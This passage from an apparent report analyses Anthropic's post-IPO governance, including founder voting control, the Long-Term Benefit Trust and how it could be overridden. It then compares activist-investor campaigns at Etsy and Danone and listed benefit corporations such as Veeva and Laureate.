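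By then the founders were seeking more power. On 19 August, Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic was preparing to give them extra votes. It put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, though his 240 million shares are about 1.3% of the fully diluted total. The small stake shows why ordinary shares would not have given the founders control of a listed company. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders in late September to approve the 50.1% arrangement. The model was Palantir, a software company whose founders keep control through a special class of stock.

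The founders took power over the general vote mainly from investors, who would otherwise have outvoted them, and they seem to have taken some power over the board from the trust. The charter that loops described gave the trust four directors and did not mention a committee's consent, whereas in the listed company the trust fully controls three. But the trust may have had less freedom before than the charter suggested, because it was party to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published. Loops thought this agreement might already bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

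### Who can override the trust

The 2023 design allowed the trust or its powers to be changed in three ways. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also force a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said it was needed because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. The required supermajority was to rise over time.

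Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which checks claims against the earlier charter, reports that from November 2024 the override threshold was 85% for stockholders generally, with a separate threshold of 75% for the founders' voting stock. If that is right, outside investors could not have ended the trust without the founders even then. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained an override, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time either.

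After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E shares carry no economic interest and no general vote. They vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections", and on Mowshowitz's reading a challenge to the trust is one of them. Employees have in effect replaced outside investors as the group that would join the founders in any override.

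It is a sensible choice if the aim is to keep outside money away from the trust. Staff know the company well, and many joined because of its mission. But many also own Class A stock and would lose money if the trust held back a valuable product. They are also unlikely to be neutral in a fight with the founders, judging from OpenAI in 2023, where a staff revolt helped return a dismissed chief executive within days.

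Fortune (2026) reported in June that Jesse Fried, a law professor who has written about such arrangements, preferred Anthropic's trust to OpenAI's structure because a supermajority of investors could end it. His cautionary example was Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent board drew its owner, Unilever, into a political dispute in 2021. Unilever could not easily remove the board's members. Fortune puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 to $26 billion, though other factors may also have contributed. Outside investors in Anthropic can no longer end the trust on their own, because they have at most 49.9% of the general vote and need the founders to reach any majority of it.

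### A fund, a hostile bidder and a disputed model

Suppose a fund wants Anthropic to spend less on safety research and buys a tenth of all Class A shares. Even if Class A made up only half of the fully diluted total, the fund would need about 900 million shares, four-fifths of the number sold in the public offering, which would cost $75 billion at the offer price. It would get a tenth of Class A's 49.9% of the general vote, or 4.99%. It could campaign to replace the three directors whom stockholders elect, but it would lose even if every other Class A holder except the founders joined it, because together they would have only about 45% of the vote. The fund would have no vote on the directors chosen by the trust.

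The fund's vote would matter more if the founders were deadlocked. The founder share would then follow the Class A vote, so the fund's tenth of that vote would count for about a tenth of the total, twice its usual weight. Otherwise the fund could argue in public, sell its shares or sue over the balancing duty.

Suppose a rival offers $150 a share, about 70% more than the closing price on 20 November. The bidder can bypass the directors and buy directly from stockholders, and most holders of Class A might well accept. But if the founders refuse, the bidder could buy every other share in the company and still not win a general vote, so it could not elect a single director or complete a merger. The board would be under no pressure either, since a Delaware judge held in July that directors of a benefit corporation need not put price first. The founder share would stop the bid before the directors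 needed to rely on that ruling.

The outcome is much less certain if the founders like the offer. A price of $150 would add more than $14 billion to each founder's holding, or about $3 billion after the promised donations. Three directors owe their seats to the founders' votes, and the seventh director could give them a majority to approve a merger. The founder share would then be enough to win the stockholder vote, because the trust's share has no vote on general matters. The trust could replace its own three directors, but their three votes would not block the sale. Unless employees are entitled to vote on a sale, the main remaining obstacle would be a lawsuit from other stockholders. The July ruling did not address what a controlling stockholder owes them.

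If the founders wanted to release a new model next week and the trustees thought it too dangerous, the trust would find it even harder to prevail. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can ask for information, give advice and urge their directors to call a board vote. Halting the release would take four votes, so the trust would need the vote of the seventh director, whom it cannot remove without the committee's consent. Replacing its own three directors would not help unless they had sided with management. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, similarly told Ortutay that if the trustees disagree with the directors, they must go to the trouble of removing them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority".

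It is unclear whether the release would even go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus that management defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic can also release a model in less time than it takes to hire a director.

The trust would have one form of pressure it lacked before November. A listed company must report a director's removal within four business days, so investors and regulators would soon know if the trustees dismissed a director over a safety dispute. The founders might accept a delay to avoid that. But the trustees could use this threat perhaps once, and only if they wanted a public fight with a company whose founders could then try to overrule them.

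### The arguments for and against the structure

The case for the structure begins with the harm an AI company's mistakes can do to the public. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that customers and suppliers can negotiate over the risks they take, while the general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for harm. Ordinary stockholders have little reason to care about such harm, and ordinary directors answer to stockholders. The founder share prevents investors from replacing directors for being cautious, and the trust lets people who do not profit from haste elect some of the directors. Morley and his co-authors add that the founders see safety and commercial success as linked, since Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology. On that view, a structure that allows continued private investment while limiting investors' control serves both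 aims.

The division of power also has some merit. A trust with full control of the board might choose directors who know little about AI or make the company fall behind, while founders with full control might come to favor whatever made them richer. As it is, neither group can assemble a board majority alone. The trustees hold no equity, and the founders' pledges reduce what they would personally gain from a higher share price. The fifth that each founder retains would still be worth about $4 billion at $83 a share.

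According to Lichtenberg, large institutions have fought unequal voting rights for years because such rights leave shareholders unable to replace managers who do badly. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". Professional investors still bought most of the offering, at a price above the advertised range. They were evidently willing to accept shares with little voting power, at least while the business was growing this fast.

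Some evidence suggests that this need not cost them money. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has compiled data on American listings since 1980. Lichtenberg reports that in this data, technology companies with multi-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The structure has also become more common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public had it, as did 41% of all companies that listed, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years.

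Selection probably explains much of the gap in returns. Founders can insist on extra votes when investors are very eager to buy, so the companies whose founders get them were likely stronger already. Three years is also a short time to judge an arrangement that can last as long as three founders stay. The founders in Ritter's data mostly used their votes to pursue their own ideas of how to make money, but Anthropic's founders say they may use theirs in ways that give up some profit, so past returns offer shareholders little guidance.

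Critics concerned with the mission have the opposite worry, that the founders may not give up enough control. Nobody outside Founder LLC can take control from them by voting. If four of the seven founders came to think that a rival's progress justified taking greater risks, stockholders could not stop them, and the trust would have three dependable votes on the board. Anthropic's commitment to safety therefore depends heavily on the founders not changing their minds. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights, discussed this problem and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

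The trustees are supposed to guard against that, but the company helped choose them. Frazier called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Similarly, the duty to consult the chief executive about new trustees could keep out people who do not understand the company, or people whom the chief executive would find difficult.

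It is also hard for outsiders to hold the trustees to their task. Under the 2023 agreement, the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust's terms, but members of the public cannot, even though the trust exists for their benefit. In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust and voting agreements, arguing that people have an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models.

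Mowshowitz also objects to the trustees' expertise, calling the trust a good governance body rather than "an AI safety body". Its membership largely supports this view. The first group did include Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. But the four trustees in place at the October filing had distinguished careers in global health, national security, economics and physics, and none was known for AI safety research. Their backgrounds may suit choosing directors, but in a dispute over whether a model is safe to release, they would have to judge technical evidence, much of it from the company they were questioning.

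## Etsy and Danone: activist investors at companies with a social mission

Anthropic's founders gave themselves extra votes so that outside investors could not take over the board. Two other companies publicly committed to a social mission without that protection: Etsy, an American online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, and Danone, the French food group that makes Activia yoghurt and Evian water. Etsy's chief executive left in 2017 and Danone's in 2021, both after hedge funds pressed the board for changes. The funds that led each campaign owned less than 6% of the company's shares.

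### How an activist campaign works

An activist investor is a shareholder who buys a stake to press for changes in strategy, management or ownership. Most are hedge funds. They look for a company whose shares have done worse than its rivals', preferably one where they can blame the management, and start buying quietly. In the US, an investor who wants to influence a company must disclose a stake of more than 5% within days, and the holdings of investors who act together are counted as one stake. A fund that stays below 5% can usually choose when to disclose its stake.

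The fund normally writes to the board in private first. If the directors don't respond, it publishes a letter with its complaints and demands. The letter is addressed to the board, but the fund also wants the other shareholders to read it, because they have nearly all the votes. The three largest managers of index funds cast about a quarter of the votes at big American companies. An index fund holds every company in a stock index, so its manager can't sell a disappointing one and has to use votes or private persuasion to change anything. Both the activist and the company's executives therefore go to see these managers.

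When no shareholder has a large block, an activist fund's own votes matter much less than its ability to persuade others, which helps explain how a small stake can be enough. Danone (2021) reported that holders of 64.09% of its share capital took part in that year's annual meeting. If each share carried one vote, just over 32% of the capital would have won a majority. A fund with 3% would have needed another 29 percentage points, which a few dozen institutions could have supplied.

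Activist investors can also profit from a campaign before shareholders vote. On 15 May 2017 the investment firms TPG and Dragoneer disclosed stakes in Etsy of 4.3% and 3.7%, and the shares rose 8.7% to $12.30 that evening, according to MarketWatch's *Etsy Shares Jump After Private-equity Firms Disclose Stake* (2017). The shares were up more than 20% the next day, though the firms had publicly done no more than file forms and ask for talks. Etsy had about 118 million shares, so the two stakes together were worth roughly $107 million before the disclosure and gained more than $20 million on paper.

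If talks fail, the fund can nominate its own candidates for the board. Since 2022, American companies have had to put both sides' candidates on the same ballot, which lets shareholders elect one or two of the fund's nominees without backing the rest. Directors who expect to lose often settle. In return for a seat, a fund typically promises not to campaign against the company for a set period. Etsy settled in 2024 with another activist, Elliott Investment Management, whose partner Marc Steinberg got a seat on the board and its audit committee (Etsy (2024)). Elliott had a 13% economic stake, according to Reuters' *Activist investor Elliott gains seat at Etsy, has 13% economic stake*, but this included swaps, which are contracts that pay an investor as if it owned the shares and normally carry no votes.

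### Etsy lists without the legal form

Etsy listed on Nasdaq in April 2015 as a Certified B Corp, with a private certification from B Lab. The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy* reports that Etsy was the second of more than 1,000 certified companies to go public. Because Etsy was incorporated as an ordinary Delaware company, its directors owed stockholders the same duties as Craigslist's had.

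B Lab meant that arrangement to be temporary. Posner (2015) explained when Etsy filed to go public that a certified Delaware company had to become a benefit corporation within four years of the state's law taking effect or two years of its first certification, whichever came later. Etsy's deadline eventually fell in December 2017. Before the listing, Etsy could have asked its founders, staff and venture investors to approve the change. By waiting, it left the decision to whoever owned the shares two years later.

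Etsy's offer price was $16. The shares nearly doubled on the first day, then fell steadily as the company faced competition from Facebook and others and grew more slowly than Wall Street expected, according to Reuters' *Etsy heading for biggest gain since 2015 after funds disclose stake* (2017). By 4 May 2017 they were at $10.62, a third below the offer price.

Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund that owned about 2% of Etsy's stock, wrote privately to the board and then published its letters on 2 May. It blamed problems with Etsy's search algorithm for slower growth in the value of goods sold on the site, according to Fortune (2017). Buyers were struggling to find items among 45 million listings, so the complaint concerned sellers' livelihoods as well as the share price.

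By then the board had already appointed a new chief executive, Josh Silverman. Etsy's *Form 8-K* (2017), a notice filed with the SEC, dates the appointment to 30 April. Silverman had been a director since November and had earlier run Skype and a division of American Express. Chad Dickerson resigned as chief executive and chair, effective 3 May, and the chief technology officer also left. The public letters cannot have caused the change, although the private ones may have. The directors could also see for themselves that growth was slowing.

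Silverman received options on 3.87 million shares at $10.62 each and agreed to take no more equity for four years. Once the options vested, each $1 rise in the share price would be worth $3.9 million to him, about ten times his annual salary. These were fairly normal terms for someone hired to turn a company round, but they gave him much more to gain personally from a higher share price than from meeting any social goal.

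TPG and Dragoneer disclosed their stakes less than two weeks into Silverman's tenure and asked for talks on "strategic alternatives", which usually means a possible sale. Etsy (2017) answered the same day that it was "focused on maximizing value for all shareholders". Its new chair, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson, said the board would consider all options for doing so, "consistent with its fiduciary duty". This accurately described the position of an ordinary Delaware board, whereas a benefit corporation's directors would have had two other interests to weigh.

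On 21 June, Etsy (2017) announced 140 job cuts on top of those it had made in May, bringing the total to about 230, or 22% of its staff at the end of 2016. That implies it had about 1,045 employees before the cuts. It had 744 at the end of 2017, so dozens more must have left without being replaced.

In November Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its B Corp certificate. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* reproduces the statement, which called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". No listed American company had yet converted. Silverman added that Etsy had been saying "over the past year" that it would not convert by the deadline. Taken literally, this would mean that Etsy took that position under Dickerson, perhaps before it heard from the hedge fund.

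### What happened to Etsy's profits and its social programs

The results published by Etsy (2018) suggest that the change of management was not what quickly turned the company's 2016 loss into a 2017 profit.

| US dollars, millions | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of goods sold on the marketplace | 2,842.0 | 3,253.6 |
| Etsy's revenue | 365.0 | 441.2 |
| Spending on product development | 55.1 | 74.6 |
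| Operating profit | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Currency gain or loss | −15.0 | +29.1 |
| Tax charge or benefit | −27.0 | +49.5 |
| Net profit or loss | −29.9 | +81.8 |

Net profit improved only because of changes in tax and currency, while operating profit fell. Part of that fall came from the restructuring, for which Etsy expected severance and related costs of $12.5 to $16.8 million. The last quarter is a better guide, with operating profit of $18.3 million, up from $3.5 million a year earlier, and administrative costs down by about a fifth. Marketplace sales growth recovered from roughly 13% in the third quarter to 17.8% in the fourth, only slightly above the 16.7% of late 2016.

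Revenue rose another 36.8% in 2018, to $603.7 million, according to Etsy's *2019 Proxy Statement* (2019). Some of the increase came directly from sellers, whose fee on each sale Etsy raised from 3.5% to 5% in July 2018. An investor would see the higher fee as evidence of pricing power, but it was charged to the sellers Etsy's mission was supposed to serve.

Etsy's social programs mostly survived. Its *Impact Update* (2018) set targets of running entirely on renewable electricity and producing no waste by 2020. In 2017 the company had reached 30% renewable electricity and kept 87% of its waste out of landfill. It still offered all employees 26 weeks of parental leave, a policy dating from 2016. The share of women among its engineers rose from 24.5% to 29.3% during the year of the cuts, but their share of senior staff fell from 48.9% to 46.4%.

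Etsy narrowed its stated mission. In June 2017 the company still described it as reimagining commerce "in ways that build a more fulfilling and lasting world". By February 2018 the mission was to "keep commerce human". Silverman thought this was narrow enough to guide daily decisions, and it also describes well why someone might shop at Etsy rather than at Amazon.

Critics can argue that investors ended Etsy's social mission. Etsy cut a fifth of its jobs, its board promised to maximize shareholder value, and the company dropped the only outside assessment it could fail. It then set its own goals and reported on them itself. Defenders can reply that Etsy existed to help small sellers, who had been poorly served by a site where buyers couldn't find their goods. The number of active sellers rose 10.6% in 2017. Etsy also spent more on product development after the campaign, although activists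 are usually thought to make companies invest less. Defenders have the better case about how Etsy was run under Dickerson, but critics are more convincing that outsiders could no longer hold it to its promises.

Etsy's management thought the social goals it kept were good for business. The company's 2018 report called its business model and social strategy "mutually reinforcing". Mission and sales still fit together in 2026. After cutting 220 jobs, 12% of its staff, in August (Howland, 2026, *Etsy slashes workforce by 12%, laying off 220*), Etsy tightened its rules on AI-made listings under its latest chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal (Wahba, 2026, *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings*). In the third quarter, the number of active buyers grew for the first time in two years (James, 2026, *Etsy CEO addresses friction of AI vs. human creativity*). Protecting human makers may well be good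 for sales. Etsy's history is weaker evidence about a commitment that costs money year after year, as holding back an AI model might.

### Danone writes its mission into its articles

Danone went further than Etsy by becoming an "entreprise à mission", a legal status that France created in 2019 and that is roughly equivalent to a public benefit corporation. Such a company writes a purpose and a set of social and environmental objectives into its articles of association and sets up a committee to monitor progress. It must also have an independent body check the results, which Delaware does not require of public benefit corporations.

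Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, proposed the change in May 2020. More than 99% of the votes cast at the annual meeting supported it, and Danone became the first listed company with the status, according to Danone's *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020). Faber called the support "mind-blowing", Just Food reported. But shareholders did not have to give up any particular profit to approve the change. When Danone announced the proposal, it also confirmed its planned dividend for 2019, according to Danone's *Update on 2020 Annual General Meeting* (2020), although the pandemic was already hurting its sales to restaurants.

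The campaign against Faber began within months. Bluebell Capital, a London hedge fund, bought shares in late 2020 and wrote to management. In January 2021, a French magazine revealed the letter, in which Bluebell called for Danone to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive and for Faber to step down (FoodBev Media's *Danone to focus on value after Bluebell demands CEO replacement* (2021)). Bluebell never disclosed the size of its stake, but it was far smaller than the 3% held by Artisan Partners, an American fund manager that joined the campaign.

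Artisan was Danone's third-largest shareholder, a sign of how widely the shares were spread. It addressed its own open letter to Gilles Schnepp, a former head of the electrical company Legrand who had recently joined the board. "On almost every measure, Danone's performance has lagged," Artisan wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *Activist investors target food, consumer goods companies* (2023). Choosing Schnepp was clever because it gave unhappy directors a possible replacement from among themselves.

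On 1 March the board offered a compromise in which Faber would step down as chief executive but remain chairman. The critics thought this left Faber with too much power and would constrain the next chief executive, according to FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021). On 14 March the directors voted Faber out of both positions. Schnepp became chairman the next day, and Véronique Penchienati-Bosetta, who ran the international business, took over as interim chief executive (IFA Magazine's *Danone CEO forced out after shareholder pressure*).

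Shareholders did not vote on Faber's removal. At the annual meeting in late April, they confirmed Schnepp's place on the board and renewed the terms of four other directors.

### Whether Danone's mission outlived Faber

Danone kept its legal status. The Mission Committee stayed in place under Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, and Danone (2022) published its annual report alongside the papers for that year's shareholder meeting. Artisan raised its stake and by September 2023 was Danone's largest shareholder, with 7%.

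Removing the status would have been hard, and there was little reason to try, because the new managers could give more weight to profit without changing the mission. Changing a French company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting, while replacing the chief executive took only a majority of the directors. The committee could report that Danone was falling short of its objectives, but it had no say over who ran the company or what return they should aim for.

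How much this matters depends on why Faber was removed. The Conversation presents him as a progressive chief executive and blames his removal more on society's expectations of companies than on the two funds. This view has some merit. Bluebell complained that Danone under Faber had failed to balance shareholder returns properly against sustainability, and a company with a legal purpose exists to strike that balance. If investors can remove anyone who strikes it differently from how they would, the company can pursue its purpose only within limits they accept.

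IMD, a Swiss business school, gives an account closer to the funds' own. Bluebell did not object to the sustainability agenda, and Danone's shares had done badly compared with those of Nestlé and Unilever, which were also talking about sustainability. Faber was also willing to cut jobs, and announced up to 2,000 cuts in November 2020.

The board's own unhappiness also suggests that outsiders did not simply overthrow a popular leader. Two people familiar with Danone told Reuters that Faber had struggled to calm directors after disputes over strategy, and that this had prepared the way for a coup before the funds stepped in (Wynne-Jones, *Internal Discord At Danone Helped Ripen Case For Activist Funds, Say Sources*). Giuseppe Bivona, Bluebell's co-founder, said the fund had noticed "a strong level of discomfort within the board" in the summer of 2020, the same summer that shareholders approved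 the mission almost unanimously.

Poor performance and a divided board probably explain Faber's removal better than hostility to the mission. But the board might have given more time to a chief executive who put profit first and performed just as badly, since the mission made it easy to suggest that Faber was distracted, and Danone's legal status did not protect Faber from that suspicion.

### Do activists cut long-term investment?

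Two cases are too few to show whether activists generally make companies sacrifice long-term results for short-term gains. Economists have compared many more targeted companies with similar ones that activists did not target.

*The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang, 2015) followed about 2,000 American campaigns launched between 1994 and 2007. It found no decline in company performance in the five years after a campaign began, even where activists had pushed for lower investment or more debt. Performance should have declined if activists were raising the share price in ways that later harmed the company.

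Research spending is the most relevant kind of investment for a technology company. In *How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?*, Brav, Jiang, Song Ma and Xuan Tian (2018) found that companies targeted by activist hedge funds spent less on research and development but went on to obtain more patents, which other inventors cited more often. The companies seem to have dropped weaker projects and concentrated on what they did best.

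In *Disentangling the Effects of Hedge Fund Activism on Firm Financial and Social Performance* (2020), Mark DesJardine and Rodolphe Durand found that market value and profitability rose at first at companies targeted by activist hedge funds, but operating cash flow, investment and ratings of the companies' social conduct later fell. With Emilio Marti, they also found that hedge funds were more likely to target companies with a strong record on social responsibility, apparently because the funds took it as a sign of wasteful management. Danone fits that pattern well, and Etsy arguably does too.

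The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods, use different methods and measure different things. All such studies are also hard to interpret because activists choose their targets. A fund may pick companies that were about to recover anyway, or ones already due to cut back. Patents are a reasonable measure of whether a company still invents, but they don't capture work meant to prevent harm. An AI company that moved researchers from safety testing to new products could look more innovative by this measure while becoming more dangerous. For spending on safety, the discouraging findings on social performance are probably a better guide.

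### Which steps would still work against a founder majority

An investor can buy shares in a company whose founders control the vote, but only a handful of funds could consider buying a large stake in Anthropic. A 2% stake in Etsy, like Black-and-White's, would have cost about $27 million in May 2017. The same stake in Anthropic would cost about $30 billion at the offer price. Founder control also reduces the expected gain, because other investors will not bid up the shares on news of a campaign if they think management will ignore it.

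An activist fund's threat to replace directors would fail, because the kind of institutions that could have decided an election at Danone cannot outvote the founder share. The fund could still produce an embarrassing protest vote by courting index funds, but the directors would keep their seats and would not need to offer the fund a seat in a settlement.

Investors who lack the votes to force a change can still publish a letter, and a founder may take some of its advice. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost more than half their value in a year, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter, *Time to Get Fit*, asking him to cut staff costs by at least 20% and to limit spending on the "metaverse", a project to build virtual worlds, to $5 billion a year. About two weeks later Meta announced 11,000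 job cuts, 13% of its workforce. Other technology companies were cutting jobs too, so the letter may have had little effect. Zuckerberg did not accept the limit on metaverse spending, and the division responsible lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023.

If Anthropic's founders responded to investors in the same way, they might cut costs to please the market and protect whatever they cared about most. They would decide for themselves what to protect, and the mission would be fairly safe as long as they included safety research and the option to delay releases.

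At both Etsy and Danone, the directors took the decisive step by voting to replace the chief executive, though no shareholder meeting had ordered it. A board can also do this at a founder-controlled company, but founders who can elect most of the directors can replace them and reverse the decision. Anthropic's founders elect only three of the seven directors, so the other four could in principle remove Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes. An activist would have to persuade the directors whom the trust elects, and those directors answer to trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price. A complaint about returns was enough to persuade Danone's board, but it would probably not persuade these directors.

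An activist fund would have a better chance if Anthropic's seven founders disagreed. Bluebell bought into Danone after noticing that its directors were unhappy, and a similar fund would watch for disagreement among the founders. If the founders deadlocked, the Class A holders would decide the vote, so the fund would have reason to seek the index funds' support.

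## Veeva, Laureate and Allbirds: benefit corporations on the stock market

Etsy never took the legal form that Anthropic has, and Danone took a French version of it. The closer precedents are American companies that have traded on the stock market as public benefit corporations. States do not count these separately from ordinary corporations, so there is no official list. The table shows nine of the best known. Ortutay named Lemonade, Veeva and Warby Parker as listed benefit corporations in November 2026. The table's last column is less certain for Laureate, Vital Farms, Coursera and Planet Labs, because it is based only on the absence of any reported change.

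| Company | Business | Listed or converted | Extra votes for founders | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate Education | Universities | Listed 2017 | Ten-vote shares at listing, mostly for its private-equity owners | No reported change of form; sold most of its universities |
| Lemonade | Insurance | Listed 2020 | No | Benefit corporation |
| Vital Farms | Eggs and butter | Listed 2020 | No | No reported change |
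| Veeva | Software for drug companies | Listed 2013, converted 2021 | Until 2023 | Benefit corporation |
| AppHarvest | Greenhouse vegetables | Listed 2021 | No | Went bankrupt in 2023 |
| Coursera | Online courses | Listed 2021 | No | No reported change of form; agreed in 2025 to merge with its rival Udemy |
| Warby Parker | Glasses | Listed 2021 | Yes | Benefit corporation |
| Planet Labs | Satellite images | Listed 2021 | Yes | No reported change |
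| Allbirds | Shoes | Listed 2021 | Yes | Dropped the status in June 2026; now called Smartbird |

Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, searched the SEC's database and found nineteen operating companies that had traded as benefit corporations by the end of 2023, all incorporated in Delaware. Most first did so in 2021, when more than a thousand companies went public in the US, and only one did in 2023. Nine held an ordinary IPO. Five merged with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises cash and then looks for a business to merge with. Two listed their existing shares without selling new ones, and three were already listed when they became benefit corporations.

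Before this wave, many people assumed that stock market investors would avoid companies that did not put shareholders first, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*. Investors readily bought shares in the new benefit corporations in 2021, but they were buying nearly all kinds of stocks that year.

### The vote to adopt or drop the status

A Delaware company adopts or drops benefit corporation status through a charter amendment, which the board proposes and the stockholders vote on. Under the original 2013 law, an ordinary company could convert only if holders of 90% of its outstanding shares agreed. Delaware cut this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020, as the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2021) recounts. The 2020 change also made it easier to drop the status.

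These fractions apply to all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In 2017, Etsy would have needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares, which are hard to get from scattered investors even if few object.

The lower threshold probably encouraged some companies to convert, but it also made the status a weaker promise. Dammann agrees with two other law professors, Steven Davidoff Solomon and Jill Fisch, that customers and employees have less reason to trust a status that stockholders can end at their next meeting. He adds that a benefit corporation that gives up a lot of profit becomes a takeover target, because a buyer could convert it back into an ordinary company, stop spending on the public purpose and sell at a gain.

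A company can guard against this by writing a higher voting threshold into its charter. Only four of the nineteen companies Dammann studied had done so. Thirteen of the others required a supermajority to change some other part of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to draft such a clause. Nine of the nineteen had multi-class shares, which protect the purpose as long as the holders of the extra votes support it, and eight had neither protection.

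At Anthropic, the founder share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which would be enough for stockholder approval under Delaware's standard rule, so nobody else could force the change on the founders. Unless the charter adds a further hurdle, the founders would need only four of the seven directors to propose it.

### Why Veeva converted

Veeva sells cloud software that drug companies use to run clinical trials and manage their sales teams. It had been listed since 2013 and was very profitable, so it was under no obvious pressure to change its legal form. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021), Veeva executive Shawah traced the idea to 2014. The board set up a committee to study it in September 2020, advised by Wilson Sonsini, which later worked on Anthropic's listing.

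The business reason was mostly about customers. A drug company that stores years of trial records in one supplier's system will find it very hard to leave, and may worry that the supplier will take advantage of this. Veeva told its shareholders that it was asking customers to commit to systems they might use for decades, and that a legal duty to consider their interests could give them "increased confidence to invest". Veeva argued that this would make its revenue more durable. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, counts the high cost of switching away from Veeva among the company's strengths, which suggests that customers had reason to worry.

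Veeva also wanted the conversion to help it recruit. In the proxy statement sent to shareholders before the vote, Peter Gassner, its founder and largest shareholder, wrote that converting would show staff and candidates that Veeva was a place where they could "feel good about giving their best". The new charter purpose committed the company "to help make the industries it serves more productive" and to create high-quality jobs. Veeva would meet both goals by selling more software and hiring more engineers.

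Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of the votes cast in January 2021 were in favour of becoming a public benefit corporation. Insiders and early investors had a large influence on this result through their Class B shares. There were about 15 million of these shares with ten votes each, and 136 million Class A shares with one vote each, so Class B had just over half the votes. But even if all the Class B votes were in favour, the Class A holders who voted must also have backed the change by well over nine to one.

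Shareholders were much less keen on conversion when management opposed it. In 2021 campaigners proposed it at 15 other companies, and all 15 boards recommended a vote against. Support was typically 1% to 3%, with a high of nearly 12% at the reviews website Yelp, according to Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations*. Large investors seem to have followed each board's advice, and Veeva's board had assured them in its proxy statement that conversion "does not diminish the rights of our investors".

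At the same meeting, shareholders approved a second change that gave them more power. Veeva's directors had served staggered terms, so investors could replace only some of them each year. From then on, all directors would face election annually. In his letter to shareholders (Veeva (2020)), Gassner called this the less significant of the two proposals, but it might be more useful to an investor who disliked how the board was balancing its duties.

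### What changed at Veeva afterwards

The most visible change was in reporting. Veeva publishes its benefit statement annually, twice as often as the law requires. The *2026 Public Benefit Corporation Report* (2026) covers the board's objectives and how the company considered the people it affects. It also repeats the 2020 argument that pursuing the purpose is the best way to build a lasting business and is therefore good for shareholders.

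Veeva has made no obvious change in strategy. Shawah said in 2021 that "nothing will change from an operations perspective", and that seems to have been accurate. By the Henry Fund's figures, earnings per share rose from $3.22 in the 2024 financial year to $5.44 in 2026, with an operating margin of almost 29%. Like ordinary software companies with spare cash, Veeva has also started to buy back its own shares, under a $2 billion programme described in Quartr's *Veeva Systems (VEEV) Proxy filing summary* (2026).

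Veeva's share price still fell, from roughly $275 when the conversion took effect in February 2021 to about $169 in April 2026. The Henry Fund's earnings and valuation figures imply the later price. The legal form is not a good explanation for the fall, because investors were paying more than 100 times annual earnings for Veeva in early 2021, near the top of a boom in software shares, and 31 times in 2026. The valuations of many ordinary software companies fell in a similar way.

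Veeva shows that a large listed company can be a benefit corporation for years without frightening investors or damaging its profits. But it has not had to choose publicly between its purpose and a large amount of money, and its purpose makes such a choice unlikely.

### Laureate sells most of its universities

In February 2017, Laureate Education became the first benefit corporation to go public. It had about 70 universities and colleges in 25 countries, more than a million students, and heavy debts from a buyout ten years earlier by investors including the private-equity firm KKR. Its public purpose was to benefit society by offering a variety of education programmes in the communities it served.

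Laureate soon began selling its businesses, leaving most of its smaller markets first. In January 2020 it announced it would consider offers for every business it owned. By the end of 2021 it had sold its universities in Brazil and Australia, as well as Walden, an online university in the US for which the education company Adtalem paid $1.48 billion. Only Mexico and Peru were left. Laureate used the money to repay debt and reward shareholders, who received a special dividend of about $7 a share in October 2021, half the IPO price.

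The public purpose had little visible influence on these decisions. Laureate presented the break-up mainly as a way to release value that its share price did not reflect. Its directors may well have discussed what would happen to students under each buyer, and the universities kept teaching. The sales also substantially reduced Laureate's debt, and its students needed the company to stay solvent.

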